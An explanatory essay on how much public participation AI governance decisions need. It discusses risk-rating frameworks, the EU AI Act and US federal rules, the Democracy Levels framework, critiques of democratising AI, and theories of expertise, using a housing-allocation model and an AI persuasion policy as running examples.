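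The 2021 proposal handles this better because it requires teams to check their ratings with experts and stakeholders at every level of risk, including low. If a team thinks a harm is unlikely but the score is still moderate or high, the team must also confirm with them that the probability is low. This removes the circularity, provided that the department checks with applicants and not just with experts. Every system then needs some consultation, so triage saves less effort, but the consultation could be small. An afternoon with a dozen applicants before officials rated anything would probably have revealed that people sleeping on sofas were missing.

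Reflecting on its own standpoint can also help a team, because recognising its ignorance gives it a reason to involve people even when the risk looks low. But this only works if the team knows roughly what it is missing. An official who has never been homeless can easily write "no experience of homelessness" on the form and still not guess which questions frighten applicants.

Another problem is that people may care a great deal about a decision that carries little risk. A training exercise in the Turing workbook describes a borough with a severe housing shortage, where homelessness applications have risen by 25 per cent in three years. The council wants a model to review every site in the area and mark those suitable for new homes. The public would still be consulted once on the list of sites, but neighbours could no longer comment on each building application. In an invented news report,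 residents protest because a similar model elsewhere has chosen a community garden as the site for flats, 100 of them affordable. One resident complains that many people did not know about the plan and now have no right to refuse it.

If a team judged the loss of the garden to be a minor, very likely harm affecting fewer than 10,000 people, the 2021 formula would give 1 + 0.5 + 4 = 5.5, a moderate risk. But the residents object at least as much to losing their say as to losing the garden. Legitimacy and equal standing are reasons for participation even where a decision does little damage, so a rule based on damage will give those reasons too little weight.

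It seems simpler to treat public concern as a separate reason for involving people, as IAP2 does, than to count losing a say as a harm in the risk rating. If every decision made without the public counted as harmful, the rating would no longer separate the cases that need participation from the rest. There is still some support for counting it as a harm, since the Turing workbook includes the right to be heard among the values that a project may threaten, and HUDERIA covers harm to democracy as well as to individuals. The Turing workbook also partly separates participation from risk by advising teams to consider involving affected people whatever a project's potential impact, although it sets no minimum.

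The public can't always help when the risk is high. If a leak of applicants' addresses could help a violent former partner find someone, the department needs a good security engineer more than a focus group. Applicants can explain why a leak would be dangerous, but preventing one takes technical skill that being at risk doesn't give them.

### What the law requires

Under both frameworks, the people who decide how much participation a project needs usually want the project to go ahead. They have deadlines and budgets, and a lower rating means less work. A legal duty could limit their discretion, but the main rules in Europe and the United States require assessments much more firmly than they require participation.

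Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain *deployers* (organisations that use an AI system) to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a high-risk system. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) explains that the duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and all deployers of certain kinds of system. The Act classes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential assistance as high-risk, so a housing department in the EU would very probably have to do an assessment. It would have to describe the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it would do if something went wrong.

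*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) notes that the Act does not prescribe stakeholder engagement, so a department would not have to consult the groups its system affects. The paper suggests, however, that protecting fundamental rights and dignity might make consultation necessary in practice. That argument is reasonable, since a department can hardly describe the risks to rough sleepers without speaking to any, but it rests on an interpretation of the Act.

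The Act's timing is less settled than its wording. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most duties for high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems like the housing model. A department therefore has to check which date applies before treating the assessment as compulsory.

The persuasion company would probably not have this duty, because writing rules for a general-purpose assistant is not the same as deploying a high-risk system. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that Article 27 does not require an assessment for every partnership around a model. A public body that used the assistant to help decide who receives benefits might have to do one, but only for that use.

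In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies. The rules cover *high-impact* AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing and an impact assessment before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. They must also seek feedback from end users and the public, where appropriate, and take it into account. The rules would not apply to a city's housing department, which is not a federal agency.

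The newer rules are also weaker on participation than the ones they replaced. A March 2024 memorandum told agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones. The newer rules refer to "end users" instead, and the end user of a system that ranks people for housing is the caseworker who reads the ranking. A federal agency with such a system could ask its caseworkers for feedback, invite comments on a website, and plausibly meet the requirement without speaking to anyone waiting for housing.

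## Deciding how much power to hand over

A federal agency that invites comments through a website keeps all its power over the AI system, and so does a company that holds a careful citizens' assembly and then ignores the result. The Democracy Levels framework rates such arrangements by how much decision-making power the agency or company has given up. Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) proposed the framework for AI companies and regulators in *Toward Democracy Levels for AI*, and *Democratic AI is Possible* expanded it.

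### What passes to the public at each level

Any decision requires someone to inform it, work out the options, choose between them, decide when to start, and set the rules for all of this. Each level above zero passes one more of these jobs to a *democratic process*, meaning one in which the participants are in some sense equals at an essential stage. A referendum could qualify, but Ovadya and colleagues mostly have citizens' assemblies in mind.

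| Level | Job that passes to the process | What happens in the persuasion case |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informing the decision | An assembly makes recommendations, and company staff interpret them and write the rules |
| L2 | Specifying the options | The assembly writes complete rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them |
| L3 | Making the decision | The assembly's rules take effect, and the company has no veto |
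| L4 | Starting the process | A binding assembly meets every year, or whenever the company is about to deploy a newly trained model |
| L5 | Governing the process | Democratic bodies also decide when assemblies meet and how they work |

The company can ignore an L1 recommendation by doing nothing. At L2, the assembly's rules take effect unless the company acts, and the company can change them only through a procedure or on grounds it set in advance. This is a real transfer of power even though the company keeps a veto.

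An assembly's power at L3 is limited. Its rules must be technically and legally feasible and stay within its *remit*, the question the company gave it. The company also chooses when to ask. It could therefore grant an assembly binding power over the assistant's sense of humour but none over persuasion. For this reason, the framework rates each area of decision separately, and a company that advertises one level for everything it does is not using the scale properly. A company might be at L2 for releasing new models and at L4 for its model specification, the written rules for how its model should behave.

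A company could obey one assembly and never call another. L4 removes that option because a new model, which might have been an excuse to drop the old rules, triggers the next assembly. At L5 the company also gives up control over what triggers an assembly. Ovadya and colleagues describe a "constitutional order" with checks and balances, which might divide the work between several bodies chosen by lot. One could set the agenda, another could write the rules, and a third could review how well the first two were working. Even then, the company may have set the limits on what these bodies control.

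### The risk of a binding promise

How well a high level works depends on the process that receives the power. Suppose the company promises to obey an assembly that meets for one weekend and hears mainly from people with stories of manipulation. The members vote to ban all appeals to emotion. The assistant then refuses to tell a smoker what his death would mean for his children, even though he asked it to be as blunt as possible. At L1 the company's staff would probably notice the problem and write a narrower rule, but at L3 they have promised to follow the assembly's decision.

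Ovadya and colleagues warn that a process with more power than its quality justifies is likely to cause a backlash, either because someone subverts it or because a decision that sounded good turns out badly. They therefore set conditions for moving up the levels, in three groups:

- *Process quality* covers whether the participants are representative, well informed and able to deliberate properly. It also covers whether their decision is specific enough to act on, whether the process can withstand manipulation or a low turnout, and whether outsiders can understand and check it.
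- *Delegation* covers whether the company has fitted the process into its normal operations, whether it has committed itself to the result, and whether it is able to bind itself at all.
- *Trust* covers whether the public knows about the process, is willing to take part and accepts it as legitimate, and whether anyone outside can hold the company to its promise.

Different people are responsible for each group. An outside organisation, working much like a polling firm, usually runs the assembly and answers for its quality. This separation makes fraud harder and lets one company benefit from improvements that another paid for. The company is responsible for delegation, but trust depends on everyone else, so a company cannot reach a high level by goodwill alone. If no journalist, regulator or campaign group is watching, it could break a rule the assembly wrote without anyone noticing.

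It is easy to overlook whether an organization can bind itself to what the public decides. The company might sincerely promise that its assistant will never exploit a user's loneliness, then find that it can't train the model to follow that rule reliably. The housing department may not be legally able to promise to do what an assembly decides, because the law gives the decision to officials, who are expected to use their own judgement.

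An existing institution can also rate high on power but low on quality. Ovadya and colleagues place the content decisions of Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for delegation, within a very small remit, but below L1 for how well its members represent the public.

The remit could limit the damage from a bad decision by having the rules expire after two years, or once a model passes a particular test. The company could also limit it by starting at L2, with a veto it hopes not to use, and giving up the veto after a few assemblies have gone well. But a company that likes having a veto can always say that the process is not good enough yet. It is fairer to compare the process with how the company decides now, and a meeting of its own managers would score very badly on representation. Ovadya and colleagues also prefer to judge organisations by improvement on the status quo rather than against a perfect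 democracy.

To help with the judgement, they provide a *Democratic System Card*, a form for recording how a particular process handles each of these properties. They fill one in for an imaginary assembly on AI persuasion, run for the British government. A hundred people, chosen by lot to match the population by age, gender, region, education and home ownership, meet for six full days and four evenings. They deliberate for 60 hours, with independent facilitators, and hear from experts, stakeholders and officials.

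The card rates their deliberation highly. It also notes that the organisers set the initial agenda, that a sample of a hundred people leaves out many smaller groups, and that the recommendations are too general to carry out without interpretation. The government promises to respond publicly and to carry out what it accepts "to the maximum extent possible". According to the card, nobody will know for years how fully it kept that promise. By the framework's definitions, this assembly is at L1. Its deliberation might justify giving it more power, but its members would first have to write rules that officials could apply without interpretation.

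Another card covers the Habermas Machine, a real tool that uses language models to turn a group's opinions into a statement most members might endorse, then revises it using their criticisms. The card shows that the tool doesn't make the group representative or inform its members, and that someone might sway the result by pretending to hold an extreme opinion. A company could use it to help an assembly find common ground, but it would be a poor replacement for the assembly.

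The card's weakness is that the people who run a process can fill it in themselves, and there is even a template that a language model can complete as a first draft. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that participation in AI governance, especially by American public agencies, has become very good at recording what communities say without letting it constrain the institution. A card with thirteen completed boxes could easily do the same. The boxes on delegation offer some protection, because it is hard to present a company's freedom to ignore the result as a concession.

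### Choosing a level

The first version of the framework gave no guidance on when a higher level was justified. Ovadya and colleagues later added a Levels Decision Tool, a list of questions under ten headings. Arrows show whether a yes answer is a reason for a higher level, a lower one, or either, depending on the context. The table gives the main examples.

| Heading | Reasons for a higher level | Reasons for a lower level | Could go either way |
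|---|---|---|---|
| General trust and legitimacy | Serious public concerns or effects on third parties | A private technical or operational matter | No clear consensus among experts |
| External stakeholders | Conflict that makes it tempting to do nothing | – | – |
| Internal stakeholders | Disagreement among staff; staff who want to benefit the public | – | A strict hierarchy |
| Government risk | Little oversight | Clear existing law | Close scrutiny; complicated regulation |
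| Collective intelligence | Need for varied views or local knowledge; high uncertainty | Complex interdependencies | – |
| Viability | – | Legal, technical or organisational obstacles | Political obstacles |
| Resources | A budget that matches the importance of the decision | – | – |
| Speed | – | An emergency | A tight deadline |
| Adaptability | – | Rapid change, unless the process repeats or adapts | – |
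| Novelty | – | – | Being among the first to try it |

The last column may look vague because the same condition can work both for and against handing over power. In a strict hierarchy, for example, the chief executive can order everyone to obey an assembly, but people used to taking orders from above may have little respect for it. A company that is first to hand over a certain kind of decision may win respect and news coverage, but it also takes on risks that nobody has faced before.

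In the persuasion case, several answers favour a high level. The rules affect people who never use the assistant, few laws cover the subject, and people in different countries disagree about it. The company is also a poor judge of how much persuasion is acceptable, because it earns money from the assistant. However, rules on persuasion are closely connected to rules on honesty, medical advice and fiction, so a change that looks small to an assembly could affect the whole model specification. The company's lawyers may doubt that it can bind itself, and each new model may be persuasive in ways the assembly never considered. The lack of expert consensus leaves more room for the public's values, but it also makes it harder to brief an assembly well.

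The tool has no rule for combining these answers, and it doesn't weight or rank the questions. Counting arrows would be silly because it would give an emergency no more weight than an organisational obstacle. Two managers could agree on every answer and still choose different levels. One might choose L1 so that staff could fit the assembly's wishes into the rest of the specification. The other might choose L4 because the company has a financial interest in the answer and each new model will need new rules. Ovadya and colleagues present the tool as an aid to thinking and say they are deliberately agnostic about which decisions should be democratic. That is reasonable for researchers, but it means a company determined to keep control can do so even if it answers every question honestly.

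Vroom and Yetton's questions and the Turing Institute's risk formula produce an answer, although a small change in wording can alter it. The decision tool presents the conflicts more openly but is harder to enforce.

Its treatment of rapid change also shows that each level is not always just a stronger version of the one below. If models change every few months, a single binding decision at L3 may be the worst choice, because the rules soon go out of date and the company has promised not to change them. The company could amend the rules at L2, and a new assembly could do so at L4. A company that found L3 too rigid might therefore do better to hand over more power than to take some back.

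Many of the questions concern what the deciding body stands to gain, including whether it needs to be trusted, whether it could avoid criticism or a regulatory backlash, and whether its staff want to serve the public. The relative whom a user wears down is considered mainly under the question about third parties.

The housing case is clearer, mainly because the department can split the decision up. How to store applicants' records securely is a technical matter and can stay at L0. The order of priority among applicants depends on local knowledge and arouses strong public concern, which favours a high level, but clear law already covers part of it, so L2 seems about right. Applicants and other residents would write the order of priority, and the department could veto it only on grounds announced in advance, such as a breach of discrimination law. Caseworkers would still make urgent decisions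 about who gets a bed tonight, under the rules that applicants and residents had written.

### When the moral case is strongest

Apart from the tool, Ovadya and colleagues name three conditions that strengthen the moral case for handing over power:

1. The decision has costs or benefits for third parties that the deciding body does not bear itself.
2. The people affected cannot easily or reasonably opt out.
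3. The effects are large enough to make up for the cost of the democratic process.

They suggest these conditions might cover a regulator's limits on relationships between people and AI, a laboratory's safety thresholds for releasing a more capable model, and a major change to a model that many people depend on emotionally.

The conditions explain why some of the company's choices call for more participation than others. A user who finds the assistant too pushy about exercise can switch that feature off or leave. The relative fully meets the first two conditions. The third depends on how often people use the assistant to manipulate others and how badly those others are hurt, which the company may not know. So it may need to do some research, perhaps including a small consultation, before it can tell whether a larger process is justified.

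The third condition also needs some care, because a decision may have enormous effects and still gain nothing from a democratic process if the process would lead to the same result as the company's managers. If the goal is better outcomes, the resources the process requires should be compared with the difference it is likely to make. People who value participation for the sake of equal standing will reject that comparison, and the conditions include no way to weigh their view.

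Housing applicants meet all three conditions more plainly than anyone in the persuasion case. A bad ranking harms them and not the officials who chose it, they have no other department to apply to, and some could die. But the housing department answers to an elected council, and the company does not. The conditions don't include this difference, although it matters a good deal to people who think elected governments should deal with AI.

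### Individuals, governments and shareholders

The simplest objection is that people know their own interests best and should choose for themselves as long as they harm nobody else. Ovadya and colleagues largely agree. They would leave most decisions to individual users and use democratic processes when choices affect society as a whole, harm other people, or differ from what users would choose after reflection. They add that switching between AI systems is often difficult, especially when a system is built into a phone or another product.

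This reply works well for harm to others, as in the case of the relative. It is weaker when the concern is that a person's momentary choice may differ from their considered one. A smoker who wants the assistant to frighten him into quitting may have thought about it for years, and an assembly that had discussed manipulation for a weekend would know less about his situation than he does. The assembly could limit what the assistant does by default and let him choose something stronger.

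Others would leave the matter to governments, since companies have a poor record of fixing the harm they cause. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper broadly in favour of participation, supports part of this view. It argues that democratic institutions and law are better for settling some values and rules, and that matters such as the coercive enforcement of law need stronger legitimacy than participation can give. Ovadya and colleagues accept that government action is crucial but think it is not enough, because companies know more about their own systems and can act faster, AI crosses borders, and some governments are not fully democratic. They also hope that industry can test new democratic methods that governments could adopt later.

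For rules on persuasion, which apply in many countries at once, that is a fairly good answer. But the decision tool weakens it by listing, among the reasons for a higher level under close scrutiny, the chance that giving up some power early will bring more favourable regulation. A company could therefore hold an assembly partly to persuade lawmakers that they need not act. If lawmakers agreed, the public would have the company's promise instead of a law, and at L1 or L2 that promise would be weak.

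A third objection, associated with the economist Milton Friedman, is that companies serve society best by maximising profits for their shareholders. Ovadya and colleagues reply that this holds only if companies pay for the harm they do to others, which usually requires effective government action. Shareholder pressure is also slow and imprecise. They add that shareholders may come to value public trust more as AI becomes more important.

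That last argument supports participation only while participation is profitable. At L1 the company can take advice that helps its reputation and ignore the rest. An L3 promise matters most when the assembly wants something expensive, such as a ban on the persuasive sales messages that bring in much of the company's income. Shareholders who had backed the assembly for the sake of trust would then have good reason to oppose it. So the reply to Friedman has to rest on the harm to other people, with shareholders' interests as an additional argument that may stop applying.

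### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich makes the most systematic case against the demand for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He raises five objections: AI does not create a need for legitimacy that participation would have to meet; participation overlaps with existing governance; it uses so many resources that it causes injustices; it is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own; and it is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would instead improve the democratic quality of administration and the executive. Maas and Moreno Inglés set out to answer his doubts about the burdens of participation.

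The first objection is the weakest when applied to the company. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) notes that automated decision systems affect people's careers, education, health care and even liberty, whether a government or a private firm runs them. Such power needs justifying for many of the same reasons as a state's power does. But the paper also holds that the right way to justify power depends on the kind of power and on how burdensome the method is. The need for justification answers Himmelreich's claim that there is nothing to legitimise, but it doesn't show that a binding assembly is required, since a law or a right of appeal might be enough.

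In the housing case, a new assembly might duplicate what already exists, since applicants can complain to a councillor or go to court, and the council can cancel the model. The relative in the persuasion case has almost no similar recourse. The framework has no direct question about whether people already have democratic control over a decision, though the questions about clear law and limited oversight come close. Even where channels exist, they may work badly. But if *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* is right that agencies have learned to absorb public input without yielding to it, they could do the same with an assembly unless it had real power.

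The framework only partly addresses the resources that participation requires. The imaginary British assembly would take 6,000 hours of members' time, and at L4 the company might have to repeat something like it every year. Ovadya and colleagues point out that not everyone has to take part, and their card includes a check on whether those who do are properly paid. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that cities already pay for public consultation on physical infrastructure, and that high-impact AI deserves a similar investment. Neither reply fully answers the worry about injustice, because if the housing department pays for the assembly out of the budget for beds, applicants bear the cost whether or not they are members.

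The framework deals best with moral short-sightedness. Its quality conditions are meant to keep an uninformed or unbalanced group from gaining power that it will misuse, and an L2 veto gives a company time to catch a bad rule. *The urban right to AI* accepts that organised interests can capture participatory bodies and that local deliberation can reproduce exclusion, and it calls for training and explicit rules to guard against co-optation. Even so, a representative, well-informed assembly could meet every condition on the card and still decide that drug users should come last for housing, because the card assesses how people reached a decision, not whether the decision was just. Ovadya and colleagues agree that democracy also requires human rights and the rule of law, which their levels do not measure.

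Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight plausible-sounding sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, though they accept that democratising AI may still have drawbacks. Himmelreich's fifth objection looks like one of the harder ones to dismiss, at least in the housing case. The framework tracks how much power moves from the deciding body to a democratic process, and a process whose participants mirror the city's population gives most of that power to people with secure homes. An applicant ranked last because a record is missing would gain little from it. An official who could correct the record and overturn the ranking the same day would help him much more, and Himmelreich's alternative could include that kind of administrative improvement.

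## Which questions belong to experts and which to the public

In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Robert Dahl, who gave the all-affected principle its modern form, named three criteria for judging a way of making decisions. A person has good reason to accept it if it tends to produce the decisions she would have made herself (*personal choice*), if it gives the decision to people who understand the matter better than she does (*competence*), or if it saves time and attention she would rather spend on something else (*economy*).

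The three criteria can conflict for a single person, such as a woman with a heart condition who has applied to the city for emergency housing with her nine-year-old son. By the first criterion, she should want a say in the ranking, since other people may not rank her where she would rank herself. By the second, she should want a doctor to judge how dangerous a winter outdoors would be for her, and a statistician to check that the model identifies cases like hers. By the third, she should want the department to proceed without taking up her time, because she already spends her mornings in queues at advice centres. These are all her own reasons, so the conflict is not simply between the public and the experts.

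The criteria also favour different people across the city. A vote of all residents would match the largest number of personal choices, and people with secure homes would win it. The competence criterion favours a smaller group, and the economy criterion favours whoever is already doing the work. Dahl gave no formula for combining the three criteria, and he did not expect one form of authority to suit every decision.

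Competence is the hardest criterion to apply because people disagree about who has it. The department's data scientist knows how the model works, a caseworker knows how people fill in the form, and the applicant knows why she left a box blank. The quality question in the Vroom-Yetton model covers whether some solutions are better than others, but not who can identify the better ones.

### Experts without certificates

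In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) try to work out who counts as an expert when political decisions involve science. They begin with a dilemma for governments, which risk paralysis if they refer technical decisions to the widest democratic process and popular opposition if they rely on the best expert advice.

According to Collins and Evans, social scientists and the public in the 1950s and 1960s generally let trained scientists speak with authority on their own fields and often on other fields too. Sociologists then studied how scientists settle disputes and found that experiments and theories are never quite enough to end them. They also found that people outside the profession sometimes knew things the scientists did not. These findings gave good grounds for including people other than certified experts in technical decisions, which addressed what Collins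 and Evans call the *problem of legitimacy*. They left a *problem of extension*, because nobody could say how far beyond certified experts participation should go. Waiting for scientists to agree doesn't help, because political decisions have to be made sooner than that, as when a city needs a ranking by November and researchers are still arguing about how to predict harm.

Collins and Evans draw the line at specialist experience. They reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms. Somebody who has learned a specialist skill by doing it is an expert, with or without a degree, and they call such a person an *experience-based expert*. These people belong to small groups and are not spread evenly through the population. Collins and Evans then distinguish several kinds of expertise:

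- *Contributory expertise* is enough knowledge to add something to a field. The data scientist has it in modelling. An outreach worker who has spent ten winters finding people in doorways has it in how homelessness goes unrecorded.
- *Interactional expertise* is enough to hold an interesting conversation with specialists without being able to do their work. Sociologists who study physicists try to acquire it.
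- *Referred expertise* comes from having contributed to a related field. It helps the manager of a large scientific project to direct specialists whose work she could not do herself.

Collins and Evans's main example is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills there. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how rainwater moved over the ground. They had also kept sheep for decades near the Sellafield nuclear plant, on grassland that was already mildly radioactive. Collins and Evans judge that the farmers had more expertise than the ministry's scientists in some respects, but the scientists were reluctant to take their advice.

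The farmers could have contributed without learning radiation science if the scientists had learned from them and combined the two bodies of knowledge. When scientists are unwilling to do this, Collins and Evans suggest a go-between who understands both sides, such as a scientist from Greenpeace. AIDS activists in the United States did something harder and learned the language of clinical trials themselves. In the housing case, the outreach worker could be the go-between if she knew enough about the model to explain to its developers why "no fixed address" covers several different situations.

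On this view, being homeless does not by itself make someone an expert. Collins and Evans point out that a person can have huge experience of lying in bed in the morning without having gained any skill. An applicant who has helped thirty others through the form probably has specialist knowledge, while one who applied last week may not. The newer applicant still has a right to take part as a stakeholder, which Collins and Evans keep separate from the rights that come with expertise. Scientists outside their own specialism count as ordinary citizens under this theory, so a famous physicist on a panel about AI persuasion has no more technical standing than a bus driver.

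The theory is weakest on which kinds of experience to admit. Collins and Evans concede that they have almost nothing to say about why astronomy should be admitted and astrology excluded, beyond an appeal to how Western science works. The housing department would face less obvious cases. A landlord who has let rooms for twenty years may say that he can tell which applicants will cause trouble, and the department would have to decide whether that is expertise or prejudice. Collins and Evans also admit that the more common problem in practice was still experts making pronouncements behind closed doors. An agency could misuse a test of expertise to keep people out, although Collins and Evans hope that a clear limit on participation might make nervous officials more willing to allow it.

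### Widening the circle

Klinke and Renn (2012), in *Adaptive and integrative governance on risk and uncertainty*, sort risks by three things that make them hard to handle, which *A Framework of Adaptive Risk Governance for Urban Planning* (2013) defines. *Complexity* means that many causes interact, so it is difficult to trace an effect to any one of them. *Scientific uncertainty* means that knowledge is limited or missing, so nobody can say exactly how likely a harm is or what form it might take. *Ambiguity* means that people draw different conclusions from the same evidence, either about what it shows or about what is tolerable. More research may reduce uncertainty, but it doesn't necessarily reduce ambiguity. Passive smoking, for example, involves little complexity or uncertainty but a lot of ambiguity.

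In a diagram of the scheme from IRPA, the international association for radiation protection, agency staff handle simple risks alone. Scientists join them for complex risks, affected stakeholders also join for uncertain ones, and wider civil society joins them all for ambiguous ones. Four questions from the housing and persuasion cases fit these steps fairly well.

| Question | Main difficulty | Who joins | Their task |
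|---|---|---|---|
| How often should the housing department back up applicants' records? | None | Nobody; staff decide | Find the cheapest adequate method |
| Why does the model miss urgent cases among people leaving hospital? | Complexity | Researchers | Trace the cause |
| What will years of daily talk with a persuasive assistant do to people? | Uncertainty | Users, and relatives of users | Help to decide how cautious to be |
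| May the assistant play on a smoker's fear of death to get him to quit? | Ambiguity | The wider public | Bring the disagreement into the open and try to resolve it |

The reasoning behind the third step is that scientists cannot calculate the right amount of caution when nobody can say how large a danger is. Too much caution deprives people of something useful and too little exposes them to harm, so the people who stand to gain or lose are in a good position to say how much uncertainty they will accept in return for the benefit.

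The second step is too narrow if it includes only scientists and researchers. A nurse who arranges hospital discharges might know immediately that homeless patients give the ward as their address, which makes them look housed. She is an experience-based expert, but a team that looked beyond the research community only after finding ambiguity would not have met her. Collins and Evans's categories would fix this because they are based on what people know, regardless of job title.

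Someone also has to sort the questions, and real questions rarely fit one category. Ranking housing applicants is complex, uncertain and ambiguous at once. If officials describe it as a complex prediction problem, they will invite only researchers, much as officials who rate a risk as low can avoid hearing from the people at risk. Ambiguity is also a poor measure of how much is at stake. People might disagree endlessly about whether the assistant should have a cheerful or a calm voice, but that would hardly justify consulting the whole of society.

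### Choosing what the experts should study

*Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, argues that affected people should take part before experts finish their work, and preferably before they start it. The report distinguishes getting the science right from "getting the right science", which means researching the questions that matter to the decision.

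The Environmental Protection Agency's study of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, shows the difference between questions for experts and questions for the public. In 1994 the agency completed a $6 million reassessment that ran to 2,000 pages and drew on research worth an estimated $1 billion. It did not settle how strongly dioxin causes cancer. Even a perfect answer would have given a town only part of what it needed to decide on a waste incinerator, because incinerators release many other chemicals. Residents may also have wanted to know whether it was fair to put another toxic site near them.

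The committee's remedy combines two activities. *Analysis*, as the National Academies define it, answers questions of fact with rigorous methods that other experts can repeat. *Deliberation* is any process in which people exchange views, consider evidence and try to persuade one another. The two alternate, but they aren't separate stages. Deliberation shapes the questions for analysis, the results change what people want to discuss, and their discussion may lead to more analysis. Scientists deliberate too, for example when they review one another's papers.

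In Chester, Pennsylvania, a largely poor and African American city with two oil refineries and a trash incinerator, a company wanted to build a plant for cleaning contaminated soil. The state's environmental agency proposed to estimate how much extra risk the plant would create. According to the National Academies, community representatives objected that residents already bore more than their share of pollution. The regional office of the federal environmental agency then agreed to study the city's pollution as a whole, including how the hazards interacted. Both studies would have been competent science, but the first could have found a small added risk without measuring the total risk that worried residents.

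The committee did not want broader deliberation for every decision. The public has mostly trusted experts with airline safety, and only a few people need to deliberate about a routine permit. The committee also conceded that broader deliberation takes time and money, that people who benefit from delay can exploit the process, and that understanding a risk better does not always lead to a better decision.

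### A value judgement inside an error rate

A common way to divide the work is to let experts settle the facts and the public settle the values. The housing department might ask a panel of residents which applicants should come first, then have its statistician measure how well the model follows their priorities. She would measure, among other things, the rate of wrongly refused families, which sounds purely technical.

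Suppose she tests the model on 1,000 past applications, 300 of them from families in urgent need. The model would have refused 750 families, including 80 of the urgent ones. She can report that the model wrongly refused 80 of the 300 urgent families (27 per cent), or that 80 of its 750 refusals were wrong (11 per cent). Both figures are correct. A family in urgent need will care about the first, while an official who has to defend the refusals may prefer the second.

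The figure of 300 depends on what the statistician means by urgent. She may have counted families in which someone slept outside or went into hospital within three months. If she also counts families whose children missed a month of school because they kept moving, the number might rise to 450, including 210 that the model refused. The error rate would then be 47 per cent, even though the model is the same. She could not decide whether missing school belongs in the definition by collecting more data.

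She also has to choose between versions of the model. Say that families and single people compete for the same space, and that she can set the model in two ways:

| | Urgent families refused | Urgent single people refused | Total households | Total people, at three per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First setting | 80 | 60 | 140 | 300 |
| Second setting | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 |

The first setting makes fewer mistakes when counting by household, and the second makes fewer when counting by person. A developer who just tells the software to minimise errors will get whichever setting matches the way the records are stored, probably one row per application. The developer may never notice having made a judgement about how a mother and two children compare with a man on his own.

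The error rate is still a matter of fact. The model refused 80 of the 300 families whatever a panel thinks of it, and residents could not have worked that out by talking. Collins and Evans warn against taking public participation too far. In nineteenth-century Edinburgh, local politics influenced what scientists believed they saw in the brain, but it would have been absurd for the scientists to consult the city's politicians about its structure. When politics has influenced a technical judgement, adding more politics doesn't always improve it. Unlike the structure of the brain, however, the right weight for a missed month of school can't be discovered from data.

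The split can also fail in the other direction, when a debate about values rests on a disputed fact. In California in the early 1990s, people argued over whether ridding the state of a fruit fly was worth the risk to residents' health from spraying the pesticide malathion. This argument depended on the flies having recently arrived in infested fruit. Some critics thought the flies were already breeding in the state, in which case spraying could not eradicate them and biological control was worth considering. A citizens' panel that carefully weighed health against harvests might therefore have been counting on a benefit that spraying could not deliver.

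So the department would do better to divide the work within each question than to assign whole questions to either experts or the public. Applicants and residents could say what they regard as a wrongful refusal. The statistician could then show them who loses under each definition and setting, and they could change their minds after seeing the results. A model contains hundreds of small choices, too many for any panel to review, so the statistician could bring forward only those where a different reasonable choice would change who gets a place. This saves a great deal of time, but it relies on her to recognise such choices and be honest about them.

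### Whether ordinary people can judge technical evidence

Juries offer some of the longest experience of laypeople judging unfamiliar evidence. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in just over three-quarters of the cases, and they disagreed no more often when the judge thought the evidence was difficult. If jurors had regularly misunderstood difficult evidence, they should have disagreed with the judge more often in those cases. But agreement does not show that the jury was right, since a judge can misunderstand a chemist's testimony as easily as a juror can.

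To test understanding directly, Hans, Kaye and colleagues later showed 480 people from a jury pool a video of a mock trial with expert testimony about mitochondrial DNA (*Science in the Jury Box*, 2011). Relatives on the mother's side share this DNA, so it cannot identify one person. The jurors understood the evidence moderately well overall, though some misinterpreted it or drew the wrong conclusions from it. People with more education, and more courses in mathematics and science, understood it better. These results are encouraging about panels as a whole, but less so about equality among their members. For example, if the graduates on a housing panel understand the error rates and the applicants do not, the graduates may end up deciding what those rates mean.

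Talking can also make a group's judgement worse. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie put about sixty people from two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, into small groups with others from their own city. The groups discussed three issues, including an international treaty on global warming. Afterwards the members' private views were more extreme than before, and more alike within each group. The researchers had made the groups like-minded on purpose. Sortition usually produces more mixed groups, but a panel made up entirely of parents in temporary housing would not have that protection.

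Even a mixed group may listen to some members more than others. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a chapter by Sharoff on how deliberation often favours people who already know the right vocabulary and forms of argument. Others struggle to express their experiences in a form the group recognises as an argument. Sharoff thinks AI tools could help them do this, but warns that the tools may introduce bias or false information.

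Evidence from actual policy decisions is broader but reveals less about what participants learned. Gilman's *Democratizing AI* cites a 2008 National Academies review which found that public participation in environmental decisions is associated with better results on average, including higher-quality decisions. Many individual cases may still have failed, and agencies that invite the public may get better results because they are better run in other ways. The National Academies' 1996 committee was more open about the limits of the evidence, admitting that many of its own examples had never been carefully evaluated and that nobody had a clear definition of success for some of the steps.

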